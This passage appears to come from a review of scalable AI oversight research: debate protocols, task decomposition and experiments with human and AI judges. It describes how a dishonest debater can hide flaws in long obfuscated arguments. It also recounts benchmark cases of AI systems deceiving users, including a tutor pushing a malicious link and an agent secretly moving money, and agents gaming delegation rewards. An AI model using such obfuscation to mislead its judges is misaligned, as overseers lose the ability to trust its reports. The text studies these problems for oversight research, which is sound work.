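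Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test proves that it is not prime but doesn't reveal its two prime factors, and there is no known efficient way to find them. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. In a four-branch version of the example, the debater splits all possible values of the smaller factor into four ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these four claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably identify it could also factor the number. The opponent can therefore only guess, and the debater then splits the chosen range into four again. It would take about 512 rounds to get down to single numbers.

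Guessing is impractical even in a much smaller tree. If the tree has four branches at each of five levels and one false claim at the bottom, a challenger who picks at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it in each debate. The judge would need almost 3,100 debates to have a 95% chance of finding it. Reading all 1,024 claims at the bottom would be quicker.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate, because the honest side could explain that factoring is hard, so a failure to find factors means little. They were more worried about arguments on physics questions, such as how a ball on a string behaves, where nothing similar distinguished the false arguments from the true ones. A debater can construct these false arguments without knowing much, by asserting many claims that would each probably be true if the answer were right and have about an even chance of being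 true if it were wrong. If the answer is wrong, about half of the claims are false, and together they can support almost anything.

The judge can't reject every long argument, because honest ones can also be long and depend on every step. A dishonest opponent can always claim that such an argument contains an error somewhere. Nearly every step the judge checks is correct, whether the argument is honest or dishonest.

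Obfuscated arguments lack one property of a clean division, because nobody can trace the fault to a part. More capable debaters would not obviously solve this, since the side hiding the flaw also becomes more capable. The problem also affects amplification, where a copy asked whether a range contains a factor can't answer reliably. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people should trust an argument only if it is short enough for someone to find a single flaw by searching, or robust enough that only many flaws could make it wrong. They believed that many important decisions have no argument of either kind. For example, an expert may be justifiably confident because of long experience but unable to turn that experience into steps a layperson could check.

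### Writing out every step

Doubly-efficient debate is for arguments that are short enough to search. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side can always win with an amount of computation that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially more.

The main drawback is that the debaters must write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge. For a change to a large program, they would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. The challenger can then point to any wrong step, so a flaw can't stay hidden in a part that nobody has spelled out. An AI system can easily do this with 1,024 steps, but the dishonest claim about RSA-2048 would need more steps than anyone could ever write. The same limit excludes honest arguments that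 are too long to write out, which the original version of debate was meant to make checkable.

### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the branching tree but no longer requires the challenger to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true. The prover then chooses a subclaim, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further. A person judges the last subclaim. At each stage, the prover gains only if it named the right direction, and its reward depends on how far off the estimate was.

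Suppose a dishonest prover has 100 subclaims and doesn't know which one is false. The estimator gives each a 99% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the prover chooses is almost certainly true, so the estimate is off by only one percentage point and the prover gains almost nothing. It therefore no longer helps the prover to hide a flaw so well that it can't find the flaw itself.

However, an honest prover can lose in the same way. If it needs all 100 of its true subclaims, the estimator can again give each a 99% chance and insist that one is false. The honest prover, too, can show an error of only one percentage point on any subclaim. The rules can't distinguish the two provers, so both lose.

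An honest prover therefore needs a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim's answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε, however the errors are correlated. A small ρ means that the conclusion doesn't depend much on any few subclaims. In simple cases, ρ is one divided by the smallest share of the supporting subclaims whose failure would reverse the conclusion.

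| Argument | Failures that reverse it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 subclaims, all needed | 1 of 100 | 100 |
| a majority of 99 studies, 50 in favor | 1 of 50 | 50 |
| a majority of 99 studies, 66 in favor | 17 of 66 | about 4 |

This definition dates from a July 2026 revision. An earlier version used conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Three of the paper's authors found and fixed the error.

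Stability affects how useful the method is, but not how safe it is. An honest estimator can still win on average against a dishonest prover, whether or not the argument is stable. But an honest prover that has only unstable arguments loses, and people miss a correct answer. The prover needs only one stable way to support its claim. For example, a programmer who can't prove that every line of code is right might supply many overlapping tests, so that doubts about any one test don't matter much.

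The proof also allows the estimator's computation to grow exponentially with the number of subclaims per step. One factor in the bound is about 4,000 for four subclaims and a billion for ten, so the bound would be useless for a prover that presented 99 studies at once.

### Rejecting sensitive arguments

A newer protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) covers the same class of stable problems with simpler rules. The defender splits a claim into subclaims and states which are true. The challenger can then either choose a subclaim to debate next or show that the argument is too sensitive, in which case the defender loses immediately.

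If the defender says that 50 of 99 papers support a claim, the challenger can object that a single misrepresented paper would reverse the majority. If the defender says that two thirds support it, the challenger picks one of those at random. If the majority is wrong, the defender must have misrepresented at least a sixth of all the papers, so the challenger has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of picking one, which is 1/ρ.

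The chance shrinks with each level and may be only (1/4)⁵, or one in 1,024, after five levels, so the debaters have to repeat the debate a few thousand times. That is far less work than reading everything, since a tree with five levels and 99 branches at each split has about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom. It is still a lot of work if a person has to judge each debate.

Li and colleagues improve on the prover-estimator protocol in two other ways. Their guarantee holds for each question instead of on average over many, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the other side does. In the older protocol, the estimator's winning strategy depends on how the prover plays, which makes training less stable.

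They also prove that if the best available way to split a problem has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs on the order of ρᵈ queries to find a flaw reliably. Such a protocol asks for people's verdicts but assumes nothing about how those verdicts are related. Better debate rules alone can't get around this limit, so further progress has to come from better ways of splitting problems or from knowledge about how people judge.

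Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural, because people should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends on fifty fuzzy judgements all being right. That seems reasonable for a review of published studies. One wrong step can invalidate a mathematical proof, but Lean's kernel can check every step. The difficult cases are those where one mistake can ruin the result and no machine can check for it. Assessing whether a company's network is secure is often such a case, since an attacker may need only one way in.

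### The case against dividing thought

All these designs assume that important problems can be divided. John Wentworth, who researches AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), argued in a 2022 post that most can't, though he described the post as deliberately one-sided. He compared amplification to an infinite bureaucracy and said that anyone who had worked at a company with more than a dozen people would know how badly people divide thinking. He also cited Relay, where most of the chains failed.

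Wentworth also gives the example of a business owner who hires a lawyer to draw up a contract. The lawyer knows the law but, unlike the owner, doesn't know what the business needs. Wentworth expects an owner with legal training to write a much better contract than the two of them together. People have had strong financial reasons for centuries to solve this problem, but he thinks they have found no good general solution. He says the same of product designers and the engineers who build their designs.

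Wentworth accepts that some work divides well, as on an assembly line. But a scheme for supervising AI has to work on whatever comes up, and he argues that one subproblem people can't divide without missing something crucial would break it.

The computer scientist Wei Dai replied that firms may be a poor guide. Economists mostly explain the inefficiency of organizations by their members' conflicting interests, and copies of one helper would share the same interests. Good coordinators are also scarce and expensive in firms, whereas developers can copy a model freely. Another participant added that developers could work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and give it to every copy, while a firm has to teach each employee separately. Wei Dai was himself skeptical of amplification and objected mainly to Wentworth's confidence.

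Wentworth answered that he had seen plenty of coordination problems at startups of about 20 people who broadly shared a goal. He attributed much of the difficulty to a lack of information, since it is hard to know which part of a joint effort helped. An engineer in the same discussion gave an example unrelated to people's interests. On his projects, changing the algorithm was sometimes the best way to solve a problem with a laser, but only someone who understood both could notice this.

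### What copies change and what they don't

Experiments with teams of AI agents provide a partial test of Wei Dai's reply. The teams that Kim and colleagues studied had a shared goal, and some had a coordinator, but they still did much worse than a single agent at planning in Minecraft. Removing conflicts of interest therefore does not stop a bad split from hurting performance. But the teams' large gains in financial analysis count against any general claim that thinking can't be divided. The teams also had a fixed budget, whereas amplification can tolerate wasted effort. The results fit neither side's general view, and suggest that the kind of task matters more than whether the workers are copies.

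Copies of a model don't automatically cooperate well either. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) discusses training a model that delegates subtasks to copies of itself. If developers reward the copies for solving their subtasks, the reward doesn't measure whether those were the right subtasks to create. This is close to Wentworth's point about knowing which part helped. The paper proposes that the delegating copy write success criteria before the other copy starts. Training this skill on the main task's reward would be risky because the same model writes the criteria and does the work, so its scores could rise without real improvement.

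*Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) uses an AI judge to assess similar agents. The judge must fail an agent that keeps passing nearly its whole task to copies, even if the final answer is right. The designers had evidently seen or expected this behavior. Identical workers can therefore have bad habits similar to a bureaucracy's if their training rewards those habits, and Wei Dai's argument holds only for copies whose training has actually given them a common goal.

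This argument mostly doesn't affect the contract example, because the lawyer and the owner can both mean well without either knowing which parts of their knowledge would matter to the other. Many copies of the lawyer wouldn't help, but a lawyer who asks better questions would, as the improvement in technical support for phones suggests. The example also sets a high standard by comparing the pair with one person who has both kinds of knowledge. Amplification can make progress if the owner and the lawyer write a better contract than the lawyer would alone. That is not always enough for oversight, since the better contract could still contain a clause that ruins the business.

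Wentworth's argument from a single indivisible subproblem is strongest when a project has many essential subproblems. If there are 100, and each independently has a 1% chance of being impossible to divide, the chance that at least one is indivisible is about 63%. However, an indivisible subproblem does no harm if one worker can solve it whole and a person can judge the result. Recursive reward modeling requires only the evaluation to be divisible, so it can also handle some indivisible work. The argument therefore applies only to subproblems where neither the work nor its evaluation can be divided and the whole is too much for a person to judge.

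More capable AI doesn't necessarily make that class smaller. Even if a model can do a week's work without dividing it, a person still has to divide the result to judge it. For example, the value of a transit network may depend on how all its lines connect. A model may be able to design such a network as a whole, but a person who checks one line at a time could approve every line of a bad network.

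## Experiments on dividing up the work of oversight

Researchers can test whether people who judge work one piece at a time would notice that the whole is bad, but so far they have mostly used small problems. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight designs in production.

### Judging one step of an argument

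After its programming relay, Ought (2020) ran an early test using Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then argued for the claim, true or not, using subclaims and quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes meant to undermine the argument. Each judge saw one step, without the review or the other steps. Some judged how likely a subclaim was given the quotes, and others how likely the main claim was if all its subclaims were true. The argument passed only if the judges found every step likely.

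People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. Judging the steps worked better, but the improvement depended on how Ought combined the judges' estimates. With the best rule, which Ought found only after seeing the data, the judges accepted 10 of 24 true claims and one of 25 false ones. Under this rule, a single judge who thought a step very unlikely could usually reject the whole argument. Under a more ordinary rule, a step passed if about three quarters of its judges rated it above 50%, and the judges accepted 12 of the true claims and 9 of the false ones.

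The rule mattered so much, even in arguments of only one to five steps, because judges disagreed widely about the same step. Under the ordinary rule, half of the true claims failed. With about four steps per argument, that is the expected result if each sound step independently had an 85% chance of passing. At that rate, an argument with 20 sound steps would pass only about 4% of the time. Ought expected larger trees to do better because each step could be simpler, but for that to happen, the steps would have to become much easier to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* makes a related point about AI safety research, where experts may disagree about some subtasks even though oversight designs assume that one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. Splitting the task is still useful if each subtask is easier to judge than the whole.

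Some of the mistakes came from what the judges couldn't see. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotes called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence for this was scattered through the review, and no short quote could convey it. In another argument, the main claim was that a reviewer was glad about a banned film's political message, but the subclaims showed only that the reviewer was glad the film was spreading. The second expert couldn't point out this gap because they could reply only with quotes. Judges also rejected true claims, such as when a review made clear over two paragraphs that a film was good but no single sentence showed it.

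### Summaries of summaries

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) applied a similar division to much longer texts. A program cut each book into about 200 passages. A version of GPT-3 summarized the passages, then summarized groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the whole book. To train it, people wrote summaries at different levels and chose the better of two that the model had written. They didn't have to read the whole book, which took over 12 hours on average. Reading and summarizing a book took more than 50 times as long as one of these small tasks.

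The final test used 40 popular books from 2020, which the model had not seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and over 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes got the same scores but were much better on average. The model's summaries of whole books scored lower than its work on any of the subtasks.

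Part of the reason is that, above the lowest level, raters judged a summary against the summaries it was based on, not against the book, so a mistake in one of those looked like a fact. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, for instance, someone asks for the main character's hand. The model called this a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter shows that it is an invitation to dance. Someone summarizing the next level up would have had no reason to doubt the proposal. Wu and colleagues suggest letting raters consult the original text, which could help them catch such errors if they knew where to look.

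Anyone with the full set of summaries can easily trace that mistake by following the proposal back to its passage. A lack of coherence is harder to trace. The book summaries often read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned his presidency. Wu and colleagues also describe books in which small details show growing love or resentment. Each detail may be too minor for a chapter summary, so every chapter summary can be reasonable while the book summary misses the main theme.

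More training on the upper levels of the tree didn't improve the results, though it should have helped with coherence. A model trained only on the first branch did about as well as one trained on the whole tree. The researchers could not fully explain this. One possible reason is that raters agreed less when they worked from less coherent summaries. Current models can read a whole novel at once, so it no longer has to be split into passages for them, but a person who wants to check the summary still has to read for 12 hours.

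### Separate answers and honest reasoning

Withholding context also has an advantage, which a later experiment measured without human judges. A language model's written reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. But a model can settle on an answer for other reasons and then write a justification, which would mislead anyone who checks the reasoning. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) compared three methods on four sets of questions, using one model. The model either reasoned step by step, wrote and answered subquestions in one continuous text, or answered each subquestion separately without seeing the rest.

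Answering subquestions separately gave the most faithful reasoning but the lowest accuracy, and step-by-step reasoning did the reverse. Answering subquestions in one continuous text fell in between on both measures. This makes sense because a model that can't see the main question has little opportunity to slant its answer toward a conclusion, but it also lacks context it may need. For oversight, some loss of accuracy may be worth accepting if the reasoning is easier to trust. The 2023 results don't show how large the loss would be for current models, or whether people find more mistakes in the more faithful reasoning.

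### Splitting 122 hard questions

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested division by cases and division by parts on a much wider range of work. The researchers collected 1,886 items from nine sources, covering specialist knowledge, factual questions, long texts and the detection of deceptive AI. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times, and its most common answer was taken as its final one. Over 420 people, none recruited for expertise in the subjects, also took part, with at least three answering each item. The researchers dropped one source that was too easy for the model and used some items to tune their methods, which left 952 items for testing. The majority human answer was right on 49.9% of these, and the model's answer was right on 68.9%.

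The best rule for sending low-confidence items to people raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain of only about four correct answers. People were right and the model wrong on just 85 items (8.9%), so even perfect routing would have reached only 77.8%. The rule sent 9 of those 85 items to people. The model's confidence averaged 65% on the 85 items, compared with 52% on items that both sides got wrong, so routing by low confidence tends to select questions that are hard for everyone. On the deception items, confidence was no better than chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones. A third of the 85 items came from the deception sets, although these made up only a fifth of the test.

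Xu and colleagues then divided the work within each item. They used only items on which the model was least confident, with 122 for the test. GPT-5-mini split each item into subtasks, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer. Subtasks with confidence below 80% went to a person, and the model combined all the answers into one. Items had an average of 8.86 subtasks, and people received 20% of them. The table gives the number of items each arrangement got right.

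| Items | Number | People alone | AI alone | Split into subtasks | Subtasks sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fact search (FACTS Search) | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 48.6% |
| questions on long stories (QuALITY) | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 0.5% |
| specialist questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 32.6% |
| reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench) | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 23.0% |
| graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 21.2% |
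| deception (three sets) | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 | 2.3% to 12.5% |
| all | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 | 20.0% |

Splitting raised accuracy over people alone by 10 percentage points on fact search, 25 on long stories and 18 on Humanity's Last Exam. The fact-search gain is the clearest example of a useful division between people and AI. Fact-search questions often require several separate facts, such as the year of an event and then who took up a post that year. The model had low confidence in particular facts, people could look those facts up, and neither step required knowing the whole question.

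The gain on long stories is less relevant, because the model sent people almost none of the subtasks and the result was the same as for the model alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain comes from two questions, one about a note in a Scarlatti sonata and one about textiles. Breaking these questions up gave people something specific to look up.

On GPQA Diamond, splitting lowered accuracy by 41.7 points. Most of these questions required combining several pieces of expert knowledge at once, and the only one answered correctly after splitting was about a chemical synthesis, which proceeds in steps. For some questions, the model answered every subtask with at least 90% confidence and sent none to people, but the final answer was wrong. The drop may be exaggerated. The correct option always came first in this set, and people chose the first option more often here than elsewhere, which may have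 raised their accuracy on the unsplit questions.

The model failed some of the logic puzzles for a simpler reason. It translated each character's statement into formal logic with full confidence, which was the easy part, but it did not create a subtask for the step that decided the answer, which was working out which statements could be true together.

### Gardening advice

The deception items show most clearly how splitting a task can lose the original question. Each item was a conversation or a record of an AI agent's work, and the question was whether the AI's behavior was suspicious. The paper's introduction says that splitting changed nothing on these items, but the detailed results show that splitting gave the wrong answer on all 17.

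In one case, an AI tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini split the oversight of this conversation into ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorized account. GPT-5-mini produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and checking payments, answered them all confidently, and sent none to people. In a third, the subtasks did include checking the false claim that an assistant was promoting, but the ones for people were about sources and other possible motives. None of the three splits included a subtask on whether the AI was being deceptive.

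A missing question may not fully explain a score of zero. About a third of the records in the original deception sets show harmless behavior, so a system that always answered "no" would normally get some right. Perhaps the combined answer was often something closer to gardening advice than a yes or no. The 17 items may also have happened to include no harmless ones.

Xu and colleagues tried only one way of splitting items, so the zero is weak evidence of what a better split could do. They propose having the model write different subtasks for deception items, such as checking whether the assistant's behavior in a passage fits its stated goal. This would probably have exposed the money transfer, since the evidence was in one place and a person needed only the right question and the agent's instructions. A little more of the chapter would probably also have made the invitation to dance in *Pride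 and Prejudice* clear.

Other problems can't be seen in any single part. In one of the deception sets, an assistant steered a conversation toward getting a researcher's email address. Suppose such a conversation has ten messages, and each is 1.5 times as likely to come from a deceptive assistant as from an honest one. A judge who starts with a 10% estimate that the assistant is deceptive and sees one message should raise it to only about 14%, and would reasonably let the message pass. Ten judges with one message each would do the same. But the odds of deception given the whole conversation are 1/9 × 1.5¹⁰, or about 6.4 to 1, so a judge who read all of it should be about 87% sure the assistant is deceptive.

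In this example, the judges could still find the deception if they reported how much each message raised their suspicion, instead of only whether it passed. Whether the split works therefore depends partly on the interface. The total price of Ana's trip is also a property of the whole, but anyone can find it by adding up the parts. Deception is harder to find because nobody may know in advance what each judge should report. The calculation also assumes that each message is separate evidence. If a harmless-looking question in the fourth message becomes suspicious only because of the ninth, a score based on the fourth message alone cannot reflect that.

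The evidence from individual sets is weak, since several results rest on fewer than 20 items. The routing comparison was larger but still had only an estimated 5.4% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one observed. People with relevant expertise might have done much better on the science questions. The paper is also inconsistent about whether people saw the model's answers to the subtasks. They did according to its description of the method, but not according to its analysis of the results. This matters because the analysis suggests that people relied on the model less when its answers were hidden.

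People did over-rely on the model in another arrangement, which showed them its two most likely answers with explanations. Individual accuracy on the 122 items rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on items the model had answered correctly. On items it had got wrong, which matter more for oversight, accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, and that increase could be due to chance.

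### Checking one sentence at a time

Fact-checking is easier to divide. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people and an AI system check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The AI system broke each sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence and gave a verdict. It was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Giving people those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

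The researchers also tested which parts of the AI's work to show people. Search results and quotes from the sources helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the verdict was right, but made people less accurate when it was wrong. People could check the quotes for themselves, but mainly used the verdict as an answer to follow. With the quotes alone, people's majority vote on the 280 sentences was right 84.5% of the time, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

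Routing worked better in the experiment by Jain and colleagues than in the one by Xu and colleagues, partly because the AI's confidence better predicted whether it was right. The comparison also favors Jain and colleagues because they chose the confidence threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, while Xu and colleagues used separate items. Practice may explain some of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3%, because the second group of raters could include people from the earlier rounds.

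Raters improved with practice. In a third round, individual raters working without help judged 82.7% of sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first. The quotes no longer helped them, and showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Routing still raised accuracy to 90.3%. A design that helps new raters may therefore need to change as they gain experience.

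Checking accuracy suits this kind of division because a person can usually assess one sentence without judging the whole answer. Jain and colleagues worked with single sentences because it was easier to collect reliable, correct verdicts on those. But an answer made up of accurate sentences can still mislead by leaving something out. For example, Gemini could accurately list three benefits of a drug and omit a dangerous side effect.

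### Experts who can only rule things out

Sometimes no one person knows enough to judge an answer, even a short one. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes a way to measure an AI system's accuracy in such cases. The method uses complementary labels, which mark a particular answer as wrong without giving the right one. For example, a heart specialist may be able to rule out a heart condition without being able to say what the patient does have.

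In the simplest case, there are K possible answers, and the expert rules out one of the K − 1 wrong ones at random. An AI system with accuracy A gives a wrong answer with probability 1 − A, and that answer is the one the expert ruled out with probability 1/(K − 1). If m is the share of cases in which the system gives the ruled-out answer, then

A = 1 − (K − 1) × m

With ten possible diseases and m = 2%, the system's accuracy is 1 − 9 × 0.02, or 82%. Nobody has to know the correct diagnosis for any patient. But errors in m are also multiplied by nine, so the method needs many cases. The estimate will be wrong if experts rule out some diseases more often than others and nobody corrects for it. The method also measures only how often the system is wrong overall, and most individual mistakes go undetected.

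The paper tests these estimators on AI systems' performance but does not test whether people reach better judgements. Its task has a fixed list of answers and expertise divided among people. Someone would still have to find such a list for an open-ended task like designing a transit network.

### Judges who read the whole debate

In the theory of debate, the debaters narrow the dispute until the judge has to decide only one small point. Recent experiments have mostly not tested this division of judgement, because the people judging usually read the entire exchange and decide who is right.

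Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested a very simple way of dividing the work. They asked 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question an older OpenAI model, which they knew was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have reached by always accepting the model's answer.

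Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Each participant dealt with a whole question, so neither study tested splitting questions into parts.

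Jain and colleagues found no benefit from a one-turn debate either. They showed raters the AI's arguments for and against a sentence's accuracy, side by side. Raters did no better than without help, whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong, and may have ignored both arguments. *Confirmation bias* and this result both suggest that showing people two opposing arguments can reduce blind trust without improving their judgment.

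Other results are more favorable. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser, especially if they already held mainstream beliefs. With debate, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for people.

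*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also compared debate with a single adviser, in experiments with 507 participants. Each participant read one debate or questioned one adviser, who argued for either the right or the wrong answer. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the participants started with a false general belief about the topic.

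| Arrangement | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| one judge, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| one judge, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| several judges of a debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| several judges of a debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the comparison with the single adviser is less clear than it looks. The debate group started ten points lower and below chance, so it had more room to improve. If an uninformative debate had made everyone guess, accuracy would still have risen from 41% to about 50%. Although accuracy improved by 16 points, the final score of 57.6% is only about 8 points above guessing.

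Voting gave the highest accuracy, and judges could vote without seeing each other's reasons. When groups of people discussed a debate after reading it, their accuracy stayed about the same, at 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. This helps any design that needs many judgements, because independent votes are easier to collect than discussions. But Carro and colleagues calculated the voting results from judgements they had already collected and did not test voting separately.

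The debates also had equally capable sides that were both trying to inform or persuade straightforwardly. A debater trained to win might learn to exploit the judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes a preregistered study, planned for 400 people, of whether judges favor a side because of a misleading starting figure, technical jargon, a fallacy they overlook, or length. Dividing the work into small pieces would leave less room for length, but jargon or a fallacy can fit in a single sentence.

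A tree with thousands of pieces would need more judgements than people could easily make, so developers might want AI judges for most of them. Carro and colleagues found mixed results when AI models judged the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both started far above the human judges because they already knew many of the answers, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they would judge a claim that neither models nor people could check directly.
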